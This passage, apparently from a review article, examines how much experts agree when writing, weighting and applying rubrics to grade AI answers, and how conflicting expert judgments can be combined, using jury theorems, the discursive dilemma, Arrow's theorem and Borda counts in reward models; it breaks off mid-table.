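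Even these physicians may have agreed more than outsiders would have, because they had all helped to write or approve the cases. A separate panel of 25 physicians, who had to choose between the two options in each case, agreed much less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Chandak and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which reasonable doctors could differ, so these results don't describe ordinary medical decisions. But they suggest that experts can largely agree about what a decision involves and still disagree about what to do. Graders should therefore agree more when a rubric has them describe an answer, for example whether it recommends a hospital visit, than when it has them judge whether the recommendation was right.

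Agreement also depends on which answers the experts grade. The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries had a mean absolute deviation of 0.92 points for GPT-5's answers and 0.76 for Grok-4's, with smaller values for the other two models. Bentley and colleagues noticed during practice rounds that clinicians were less consistent when a chatbot gave longer, broader responses. Agreement measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for its successor's, even with the same rubric and graders.

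### Experts who change their own ratings

Most of these studies had each expert grade an answer once, so they can't show whether experts would agree with themselves. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had nine experts who worked in language technology or the IT industry score business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. About three months later, they asked experts to repeat some of their ratings. Only 37.5% of the repeated scores were the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell by one point.

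Lin and colleagues infer that experts' standards evolve as they gain experience or reconsider their criteria. Random variation from one occasion to the next would explain the figures equally well, because scores moved in both directions and never by more than one point. An expert whose standards had become stricter would lower most scores, and the published results don't show whether any individual did so. The paper also doesn't report the number of repeated ratings, which may be as low as eight because all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth.

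The study also tested whether experts can put their standards into words. The nine experts filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for the scores they gave some example proposals. The researchers then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. Given only the expert's background, the model predicted the exact score between 20% and 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven experts, no different for one and better for one.

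Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't easily express, much as the university lecturers in an earlier section marked essays without consulting the written criteria. Other explanations are possible. A small model may make poor use of long instructions, and the method used to adjust it was designed to change individual facts, not styles of judgment. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some may have described standards they hadn't used.

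## Experts writing criteria and setting weights

The graders in the previous section all worked from a finished rubric, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same criteria or weights.

Researchers can test this by showing experts a finished rubric and asking whether they approve of it, or by having several experts independently write a rubric for the same question. The two methods can give very different results. Answer A in the chest-pain example tells the man to call an ambulance and briefly explains why. An emergency physician might write two equally weighted criteria: the answer sends him to emergency care, and it gives a reason. A family doctor might write four, also equally weighted: the answer sends him to emergency care, lists the warning signs, explains why heartburn can feel similar, and asks about earlier heart trouble. Answer A scores 100% on the emergency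 physician's rubric and 25% on the family doctor's. Yet each doctor might approve every criterion in the other's rubric, because none of them is wrong.

### Endorsing a rubric

Experts usually approve of most criteria other experts write. For *PRBench*, a benchmark in finance and law, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. A second expert reviewed and edited each author's work. An independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and agreed with 93.9% of them. A typical rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so the expert objected to about one per rubric.

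Agreement on first drafts would probably have been lower, since the second expert had already had a chance to correct the weakest criteria. The 93.9% is also raw agreement, so an expert who approved every criterion without reading it would have reached 100%. Experts who approve the same criterion can still disagree about how to apply it. When two experts graded the same answers to 101 of the tasks, Akyürek and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.589.

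Other benchmarks use a vote. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model playing a doctor asks a simulated patient the right questions. Language models proposed the criteria, and three clinical experts independently voted to keep or delete each one. A criterion stayed if at least two experts voted to keep it. Two votes out of three are weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks. If a share $p$ of doctors would keep a criterion, it has a $3p^2 - 2p^3$ chance of getting at least two votes. A criterion that 40% of doctors would delete is therefore kept about 65% of the time.

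The result also depends on the question that the panel answers. In 1975 Lawshe proposed asking whether an item is essential, which is a stricter test than whether it is valid. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply his content validity ratio to rubrics:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of experts who call the criterion essential and $N$ is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call it essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. A panel of physicians might find all the family doctor's criteria valid but call only the one on emergency advice essential.

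None of these procedures shows what another author would have included. A question that no model proposed is never voted on. Akyürek and colleagues told their authors to cover every aspect of a perfect response, but marking criteria one at a time doesn't test whether they did. A reviewer may notice a gap, but someone reading a plausible list has less reason to look for one than someone writing a list from scratch.

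### Writing a rubric independently

Few studies have had several experts write rubrics for the same question and reported how much the rubrics differed. The clearest figures come from a small check on a business benchmark. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) took 615 questions from business-school cases and automatically turned each instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria. To validate these checklists, they recruited three annotators with experience grading such cases.

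Each annotator read the case, the question and the instructor's solution, and wrote a checklist before seeing the model's answer or the automated rubric. The annotators then graded the answer by their own checklists. All three did this for the same ten questions. Their checklists had 10.7 criteria on average, and two checklists for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

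The annotators then saw the automated rubrics and rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. Three people who had written different rubrics all approved the same fourth one, so approval of a rubric doesn't show that other experts would have written a similar one.

The sample is very small. Three annotators and ten questions give 30 pairs of scores, so 46.7% is 14 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way. The gaps in scores also combine disagreement about what the rubric should contain with disagreement about how to apply it, because each annotator wrote and applied their own. To separate the two, every annotator would have to grade each answer with all three rubrics. Some of the difference in rubric length may also be superficial, since one annotator may split a requirement that another states in a single line.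 But all three annotators worked from the same instructor's solution, which probably made their rubrics more alike.

Annotators who share the same standards can also write different rubrics. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) treats a rubric as a sample of all of a task's requirements. If two annotators each pick about 11 requirements at random from the same long list, and an answer meets 80% of that list, their scores will fall within ten points of each other only about half the time. The 46.7% in the business study therefore doesn't prove that the annotators held different standards. Sampling is a poor explanation for the range from 0% to 100%, though, because an answer that met most of the list would almost never fail every criterion in a sample of that size.

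Longer rubrics would help to show whether the gap comes from sampling or from different standards. Four times as many criteria would halve the typical gap due to sampling, but a gap due to different standards would remain.

The English teachers in Brimi's experiment also wrote their own rubrics, but they started from a shared list of traits, and each teacher applied only their own rubric. Their marks therefore don't isolate the effect of who wrote the rubric either.

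The drafts behind some existing benchmarks would allow a much larger comparison. For *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had several legal experts independently draft a rubric for each of hundreds of Chinese legal questions, then merged each question's drafts into one rubric. The experts had first agreed on standards for common situations, such as urgent deadlines or missing facts, which probably made their drafts more alike. Cost may explain why such work is rare. Each expert was paid $44 to $74 per question for a reference answer and a rubric, and annotating 872 questions cost about $154,000.

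The usual next step removes the disagreement before anyone can study it. For *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had two annotators independently write criteria for each prompt. A senior reviewer then kept only the criteria that reflected a consensus and dropped those that seemed subjective, ambiguous or inessential. This should make the rubrics cleaner, but it may also remove a good criterion that only one annotator thought of. The risk is greatest for requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. The guidelines' example is a walking tour for elderly people, which should include rest breaks and accessible routes even though the user doesn't mention them. If only one annotator thinks of public toilets, that criterion may be dropped.

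### Rubrics from experts and from models

Because experts are expensive, developers increasingly have language models write rubrics. Several studies compare these rubrics with experts' rubrics, or with other rubrics from the same model. The studies show how much a score can depend on the choice of rubric, but they don't measure disagreement among experts.

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each labelled with a human preference. Automated judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the preferred answer about 58% of the time at best. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 27 percentage points between model-written and human rubrics. They conclude that models can check explicit instructions but often miss unstated requirements that people care about. The gap may be smaller on ordinary questions, because the benchmark favours difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was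 longer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

Comparing two rubrics directly is hard because different criteria may test the same thing. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) matched model-written criteria with physicians' criteria for HealthBench questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.5 with one definition of a match and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one.

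They propose a different test, which they call interventional transfer. A model makes the smallest edits that will let an answer pass every criterion in one rubric, and the researchers then check how the answer's score changes on the other rubric. Counting only criteria in the other rubric,

$$Q^+ = \frac{\text{criteria met after the edit} - \text{criteria met before}}{\text{criteria not met before}}$$

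If an answer met six of a physician's ten criteria before the edit and seven afterwards, $Q^+$ would be 1/4. A matching measure covers edits that make the answer fail every criterion.

Skalnes and colleagues applied the test to 105 HealthBench questions, using rubrics written by physicians and by three language models. Edits that lowered an answer's score on one rubric usually lowered it on the other, but edits that raised it had little effect on the other score, whichever rubric guided them. Edits that satisfied the rubrics of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, did not improve scores on the physicians' rubrics, while those that satisfied the rubrics of Opus-5, a leading closed model, improved them by a small but statistically significant amount.

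One likely reason for the asymmetry is that a good answer already meets most of the requirements the rubrics share. The criteria it still fails are more often specific to one rubric, so meeting them doesn't help with the other. The drop in scores after harmful edits is also weaker evidence of shared content than it seems. To make an answer fail a whole rubric, the model may have to damage it so badly that it would score poorly on almost any rubric. Running the same test on rubrics written by two physicians would show whether improving an answer by one physician's standard improves it by the other's.

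Gerek and colleagues measured how much rubrics vary when the same model writes them repeatedly. For each of 100 programming tasks, an AI agent examined the existing code and wrote three separate rubrics. A second model used them to score patches (proposed changes to the code). The standard deviation of scores was 0.081 between rubrics, about four times the 0.020 measured when the judge rescored patches with the same rubric. On average, a patch's score differed by about 0.11, or 11 percentage points, from one rubric to another.

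The order of the patches also changed with the rubric. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, was 0.96 between repeated judgments with one rubric but only about 0.74 between rubrics. The choice of rubric mattered far more for an individual patch than for the overall comparison between patches that passed the task's tests and patches that failed them. A passing patch scored higher than a failing one 82% to 84% of the time, depending on the set of rubrics.

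This variation comes from one model under fixed instructions, so it most resembles the occasion noise of a single author who writes a rubric three times. Several experts might differ more or less than that. The ratio of four doesn't carry over to people either, because human graders often repeat their own scores less closely than the automated judge did. With human graders, a change of rubric might therefore matter less relative to regrading.

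### Setting weights

Akyürek and colleagues tried to make weights more consistent by having rubric writers choose a level of severity before a number. A critically important criterion gets 8 to 10 points, an important one 4 to 7 and a slightly important one 1 to 3. Three negative levels mirror these. But experts who agree on the levels can still disagree about which answer is better. In the table, two physicians apply this scale to the chest-pain rubric and choose the same level for every criterion.

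| Criterion | Level | Emergency physician | Family doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to seek emergency care | critically important | +10 | +8 |
| Names warning signs | important | +5 | +7 |
| Explains that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike | important | +4 | +6 |
| Says the pain is probably heartburn | detrimental | −7 | −4 |
| Score of Answer A | | 10/19 = 0.53 | 8/21 = 0.38 |
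| Score of Answer B | | 2/19 = 0.11 | 9/21 = 0.43 |

The emergency physician's weights put A well ahead, and the family doctor's put B slightly ahead. Both can defend their weights, since the emergency physician cares most about what the man does in the next few minutes, while the family doctor has found that patients are more likely to follow advice they understand. The family doctor might still be alarmed to see B win, but rubric authors often set weights before they see any answers.

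A wins whenever the points for emergency care plus the penalty for false reassurance exceed the points for the two explanations. If both physicians had called the reassurance critically detrimental, a level that covers harmful errors, the penalty would be at least 8. The emergency care points and the penalty would then total at least 16, and the explanations at most 14, so A would win whatever numbers the physicians chose within the levels. A disagreement about the level of one criterion can therefore matter more than several disagreements about exact points.

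Giving every criterion the same weight doesn't avoid the problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that names the wrong capital of France but outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times. Rubric writers can therefore change the weights unintentionally by splitting one requirement into several.

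Their alternative is to ask a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair of criteria and in both orders. If it chooses criterion $i$ over criterion $j$ both times, the ratio $a_{ij}$ gets a fixed value $\alpha$ greater than 1, and $a_{ji}$ gets $1/\alpha$. If neither criterion wins clearly, both ratios are 1. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the solution of

$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$$

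where $\mathbf{A}$ is the table of ratios and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. When the comparisons are fully consistent, the ratios between the weights match them exactly. With $\alpha = 2$, three criteria in strict order of importance get about 49%, 31% and 20% of the total. On six sets of paired answers, these weights matched human preferences better than equal weights did.

Experts could make the same comparisons. This would reveal contradictions in one person's judgment, for example when a physician ranks warning signs above the explanation, the explanation above the emergency advice, and the emergency advice above warning signs. Researchers could then separate careless answers from real disagreement between physicians. But the comparisons give only the order of importance, and the researchers' choice of $\alpha$ determines how steeply the weights fall. The number of comparisons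 also grows quickly with the number of criteria. A rubric with 11 criteria, the HealthBench median, has 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons if each pair is shown in both orders.

Experts' weights don't always follow the apparent importance of the criteria. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with content validity ratios, which were based on what five expert personas played by GPT-5.5 judged essential. They found that 10 of the rubrics gave more weight to criteria the personas considered less essential. This shows that the model's judgments differed from those of the rubric writers, but human experts might have agreed with the writers.

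Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 thesis supervisors, most of whom assess theses in German, to weight the 35 criteria of an automated grading system. The criteria cover five parts of a thesis, and the supervisors divided 100 points among the criteria for each part. Their average weights differed from the system's defaults by 4.3 points per criterion, which is substantial because the average criterion is worth only about 14 points. The system's developers had also relied on expert judgment, but they gave 16 points more than the supervisors did to how well an introduction positions the thesis within existing research. The supervisors gave more weight to how the introduction framed the problem and whether its sources were relevant.

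The survey's published results don't show how much the supervisors disagreed with one another. An average weight of 14 could mean that nearly everyone chose 14, or that half chose 4 and half chose 24. The supervisors also reported their priorities in general, and they may weight criteria differently when they mark a real thesis.

The new weights made almost no difference to the grades when Gursahaney and colleagues tested them on 80 theses that other supervisors had already marked. With the default weights, the system's scores for each part of a thesis differed from the supervisors' by an average of 11.18%. The best of four sets of survey weights reduced this to 10.85%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. On theses with two supervisors, their scores differed by only 4.44%. Most of the gap between the system and the supervisors therefore probably came from how the system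 judged the criteria.

Weights can still matter despite this small effect. The weights for each part of a thesis add up to 100, so a thesis that does equally well on every criterion gets the same score whatever the weights are. Gursahaney and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been small partly because scores for individual criteria varied little. Weights matter most when answers have opposite strengths. In the chest-pain example, A meets only one criterion and B meets all except that one, so the weights alone decide which answer wins.

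## Whether many experts can be combined into one standard

Developers who receive conflicting weights or verdicts from several experts usually average them or take a majority vote. This removes much of the error if the experts are trying to judge the same thing and make different mistakes. If they want different things from an answer, the result is a compromise, and some ways of reaching it lead to contradictions.

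### When errors cancel

In 1906 Francis Galton examined the entries in a cattle fair competition to guess the slaughtered weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 0.8% of the true weight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled. By the law of large numbers, the average of many guesses approaches the true value if the guesses are independent, vary in the same way and are right on average. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If a thick coat had made the ox look 50 kilograms heavier to everyone, the average would have stayed about 50 kilograms too high no matter how many people guessed.

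The French mathematician Condorcet proved a similar result for majority votes in 1785. Suppose that each of $n$ voters, where $n$ is odd, has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct one of two options, and that their errors are independent. The majority is correct with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each physician gives the right verdict 70% of the time, the majority would be right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 92% on a panel of eleven. The probability falls as voters are added if $p$ is below one half. With physicians who are each right 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of eleven would be right 25% of the time.

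Experts' errors are rarely independent, even if the experts never speak to one another. Physicians learn from the same textbooks, read the same rubric and may find the same reply persuasive. Suppose that 80% of replies are clear, and each physician gives the right verdict on 80% of those. The other 20% are misleading, and each physician is right on only 20% of them. One physician is then right 68% of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right 74% of the time, and the majority of a panel of eleven is right 79% of the time. No panel can do better than 80%, because the majority of a large panel will be wrong about nearly every misleading reply. Some later jury theorems allow for such shared influences and conclude only that larger groups do better, not that they become infallible.

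Condorcet's theorem also requires one of the two verdicts to be correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard of correctness can be one that people constructed, as long as they settled it before the vote. Spring Health's rule that a missing AI disclosure counts as suboptimal is such a standard, because a clinician who ignores it is plainly mistaken. Without such a rule, there may be no fact for a majority of psychiatrists to discover about whether an answer needs a disclaimer.

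### Giving reliable experts more say

A simple majority vote treats all experts as equally reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records when nobody knows the patient's true response.

Applied to rubric verdicts, the method gives each physician $j$ two rates. The first, $a_j$, is the probability of marking a criterion met when it truly is met, and the second, $b_j$, is the probability of marking it not met when it truly isn't. The calculation starts from a rough guess at the true verdicts, such as the majority vote, and estimates every physician's rates from that guess. It then uses the rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If $q$ is the share of criteria that are truly met, the odds that a particular criterion is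 met are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\;\prod_{j\ \text{says met}} \frac{a_j}{1-b_j}\;\prod_{j\ \text{says not met}} \frac{1-a_j}{b_j}$$

Suppose that $q$ is one half, one physician is right 95% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first marks the criterion not met and the other two mark it met, the odds that it is met are 1.5 × 1.5 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12, which is a probability of about 11%. The method therefore gives the more reliable physician's answer rather than the majority's.

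Most HealthBench cases have exactly two graders, which is too few to estimate the physicians' rates without further assumptions. With two graders there are five unknowns (two rates for each physician and the value of $q$), but the four possible pairs of verdicts give only three independent frequencies.

A more basic difficulty is that the method treats any consistent departure from the inferred truth as error. If nine out of ten physicians don't mind a missing disclaimer and the tenth always marks responses down for it, the method will estimate a high error rate for the tenth and give their ratings less weight. It would do this whether the tenth physician was careless or had good reasons for a stricter standard.

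### What a precise average measures

For numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters that an average needs. Solving it for the number of raters $k$ that will raise a single rater's reliability $\rho$ to a target $\rho^*$ gives

$$k = \frac{\rho^*\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho^*)}$$

The three psychiatrists who rated AI answers about mental health had a single-rater ICC of 0.269 overall and 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their averaged ratings would need about 11 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 overall, and about 42 to reach it for boundaries and disclaimers.

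| Raters averaged | Reliability, all factors | Reliability, boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 42 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The values for three raters match the ICCs that Jafari and colleagues report for the psychiatrists' averaged ratings.

A reliability of 0.80 means that another panel of the same size, drawn from the same population, would produce similar averages. The psychiatrists may still disagree about what makes a good answer. Suppose half of all psychiatrists insist on an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI and give an answer without one a 2, while the other half are satisfied with a referral to a doctor and give it a 4. Any large panel will give the answer an average close to 3, which precisely reflects how opinion in the profession is split. If 70% came to hold the stricter view, the average would fall to 2.6 without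 any change in the answer.

Jafari and colleagues object that such averages reflect no individual expert's clinical judgment. An average can still be a good estimate, as the average guess at the ox's weight was, even though it may have matched nobody's guess. The objection matters when experts are aiming at different things, because then there may be no true rating for the average to approximate.

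One could argue that the profession's average opinion is a reasonable target. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes jury theorems in which each voter tries to identify what is best by their own standard, and the correct group decision is the one that is right for most voters or has the highest total value. Panels can estimate such a target well. But whoever chooses this target must still decide whose opinions count, and whether a strong objection from a few should outweigh a mild preference among many.

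The median grade from an odd-sized panel, unlike the average, is always one that a panelist gave. Morreau proved that the median of independent grades becomes more reliable as the panel grows, if graders' tendency to mark too high or too low is smaller than their chance of being exactly right. When a panel grades several criteria, however, the median or majority verdict may come from different people on each one.

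### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose that an answer about chest pain is acceptable only if it meets two criteria, and three physicians grade it independently:

| | Tells him to seek emergency care | Names the warning signs | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Physician 2 | yes | no | no |
| Physician 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

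Each physician's judgments are consistent, but the majority's conflict, because two of the three consider each criterion met and two of the three consider the answer unacceptable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. To hold a defendant liable for breach of contract, judges must find that a valid contract existed and that the defendant broke it. A majority can accept each finding even though most of the judges would reject the claim.

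Majority votes on individual criteria can even contradict a unanimous overall judgment. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different condition is unmet, so every condition passes by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice. Likewise, an AI answer could pass every required criterion by majority vote even though every physician on the panel would fail it.

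If three graders each marked every required criterion as met at random 77% of the time, the majority would pass every criterion but fail the answer as a whole in 11% of cases with two criteria and 31% with five. Real graders respond to what the answer contains, so their verdicts overlap more and this conflict should be rarer.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. They considered rules that turn individual judgments on connected questions, such as the two criteria and their combination, into group judgments. Their proof covers any such rule that works for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments, treats everyone equally, and decides each question in the same way, using only people's judgments on that question. No rule that meets these conditions always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

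A group can reach consistent judgments by giving up one of the conditions, as rubric designers already do. Under most rubrics, graders judge only the individual criteria, and the total is calculated from those judgments. List and Pettit call this a premise-driven procedure, and it gives up equal treatment of the questions. Treating a principal examiner's marking as correct gives up equal treatment of people. Calibration sessions bring graders closer together beforehand to try to avoid the combinations of judgments that lead to inconsistency.

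Majority voting can give consistent verdicts even when graders disagree. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that it does so whenever the graders can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Physicians who differ only in how strict they are meet this condition. An odd-sized panel's majority verdicts then match those of the physician in the middle of the line, so the combined standard is one that a real person holds. Differences in overall strictness, or level noise, are therefore fairly harmless here. In HealthBench, however, most disagreement depends on the particular case, not on general leniency.

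If there is a correct overall verdict, deciding by criteria is the better method when experts judge the parts more accurately than the whole. Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that they usually do, because experts are good at noticing what matters and poor at combining it. In one study Dawes describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the recorded features did. The researchers could use survival times to set the weights in that combination, whereas someone writing a rubric for chatbot answers usually has no comparable outcome to use.

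### Rankings that go round in a circle

Panels that rank whole answers instead of grading criteria can run into a different contradiction. Three physicians could reasonably rank the chest-pain answers A (an instruction to call an ambulance), B (a long explanation with false reassurance) and C (an explanation without instructions) as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
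| Physician 1 | A | C | B | immediate safety |
| Physician 2 | C | B | A | accurate explanation |
| Physician 3 | B | A | C | explanation with some instruction |

Suppose three physicians compare answers A, B and C. Two prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. Whichever answer the panel chooses, a majority prefers another one. These majority preferences can't provide the scores that training needs, because no set of numbers can put A above C, C above B and B above A.

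The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove every difficulty of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles. The group must prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and its order of any two options must depend only on how individuals order those two. The only rules that satisfy all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group adopts every strict preference of one fixed person.

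The theorem has limits that matter for rubrics. It applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and experts in one profession may never produce the combinations that cause trouble. It also covers only rules that take rankings as input. A ranking doesn't record whether a physician considers B slightly worse than A or dangerous, so a rule based on scores can use information that rankings leave out. Finally, the theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. For that case, List and Pettit (2004), in a companion paper also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, cite May's 1952 proof that majority voting is the only rule that meets a set of attractive minimal conditions.

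### Averaging weights and verdicts separately

Scores avoid cycles, but the result can depend on the order in which developers average. Suppose one physician gives a criterion a weight of 10 and judges that an answer doesn't meet it, and another gives it a weight of 2 and judges that the answer does. The first physician awards 10 × 0 = 0 points and the second 2 × 1 = 2, for an average of 1 point. If developers instead average the weights and the verdicts separately, they get a weight of 6 and a verdict of 0.5, which makes 3 points. The two methods differ by the covariance between weights and verdicts:

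$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i = \bar{w}\,\bar{v} + \text{Cov}(w,v)$$

Here $w_i$ and $v_i$ are physician $i$'s weight and verdict, the bars mark averages, and the covariance is −2. The covariance is negative when the physicians who care most about a requirement are also the hardest to satisfy. That seems likely for a requirement such as a disclaimer, since an expert who considers it vital may accept only an explicit statement, while one who considers it a formality accepts a hint. Averaging the weights and verdicts separately then gives the answer more credit than the experts would give it on average.

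Many benchmarks, including HealthBench, collect weights and verdicts from different sources, so nobody can calculate this covariance. Researchers could measure it by having the same physicians both set the weights and grade the answers.

Rounding the verdicts on each criterion to the majority creates a similar gap. If the two criteria are weighted equally, the three physicians in the discursive dilemma would score the answer 100%, 50% and 50%, an average of 67%. Majority verdicts would give it 100%, because two of the three physicians consider each criterion met. Scoring each criterion by the share of physicians who consider it met gives 67% again.

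If everyone accepts the same verdicts, much of the difficulty disappears. Each expert's score is then based on the same list of met criteria, so if the experts' positive weights add up to the same total, the average of their scores equals the score from their average weights. The emergency physician and the family doctor from the previous section chose different weights for the chest-pain rubric. Their average weights are +9 for emergency care, +6 for warning signs, +5 for the explanation and −5.5 for the false reassurance. With these weights, A scores 9/20, or 0.45, and B scores 5.5/20, or 0.28. Averaging the two physicians' separate scores gives 0.45 for A and 0.27 for B. The small difference arises because their positive weights add up to 19 and 21, and it would vanish if developers first rescaled the weights to a common total. However many answers the two physicians score, their combined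 scores will never produce a cycle.

This solution requires comparable scales. If the family doctor had used numbers ten times as large and nobody noticed, B would beat A by 92 points to 90. Rescaling fixes that mistake, but it also requires judging how much each expert should count. An emergency physician may think the choice between A and B is a matter of life and death, while a colleague sees only a difference in style. Dividing each rubric by its total points gives both experts the same range of scores, and the weights don't show whether that is right.

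### When weights matter little

Dawes offers a more practical reply to disagreement about weights, arguing that the choice often hardly affects the result. In one example, Dawes used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict the ratings that teachers would later give 111 graduate students. An equally weighted sum of these factors correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at only 0.19, although they were available for just 23 students. Across five sets of predictions, equal weights did better than weights inferred from the judges' decisions. Even random weights did about as well as the inferred ones, as long as each factor counted in the right direction.

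The reason is that different weighted sums of the same factors tend to rise and fall together. If two standardised factors $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of $r$, then

$$\text{corr}(X+2Y,\; 2X+Y) = \frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

If two experts weight the factors in opposite ways, their scores correlate at 0.80 when the factors are unrelated, which is the case Dawes gives. That correlation rises to 0.93 when the correlation between the factors, $r$, is 0.5, and drops to 0.50 when $r$ is −0.5. Dawes's result therefore holds best when answers that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. This fits the example in the previous section, where the survey weights hardly changed the thesis grades.

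*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strongly a rubric's criteria are correlated. It treats the criteria as signs of one underlying quality, as examiners treat test questions as signs of one ability. Its method estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward for an answer is then the quality level that best explains the verdicts on which criteria it met. The paper tests this by predicting each verdict from the other verdicts on the same answer. Given one answer that met a criterion and one that didn't, the prediction ranked the one that met it higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

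The result suggests that criteria share something, but often not much. It comes from answers by two small models, and GPT-5.5 gave all the verdicts, so the judge's overall impression of an answer may account for some of the connection between criteria. An average of 66% may also hide pairs of criteria that conflict, such as thoroughness and brevity. Yazdani and colleagues limit their method to rubrics in which every criterion becomes more likely to be met as quality rises. The calculation doesn't include the experts' different aims, since it uses one set of verdicts to look for one quality behind them.

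Dawes's argument also depends on other conditions that rubrics may not meet. The factors need to be on a common scale, but yes/no criteria vary by different amounts. Experts must also agree on whether each factor is good or bad. If one psychiatrist rewards an explicit AI disclaimer and another marks it down as cold, equal weights can't resolve their disagreement. Two sets of scores can also be highly correlated and still rank some pairs of answers in opposite orders.

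### Combining choices between answers

Reward models that learn from people's choices also combine different standards, although developers never set any weights. The usual method gives each answer $a$ a value $u(a)$ and assumes that people choose $a$ over $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Training finds the values that best fit the recorded choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that these values rank answers by their Borda count when the choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who made them or what that person cared about. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited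 data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own value.

An example shows how this differs from following the majority. It compares A and C with the fourth chest-pain answer, D, which combines the call for an ambulance with an explanation. Suppose 60% of physicians prefer short instructions and rank A first, D second and C last, while the other 40% value explanation and rank D first, C second and A last.

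| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to C | Preferred to D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| C | 40% | – | 0% | 0.20 |
| D | 40% | 100% | – | 0.70 |

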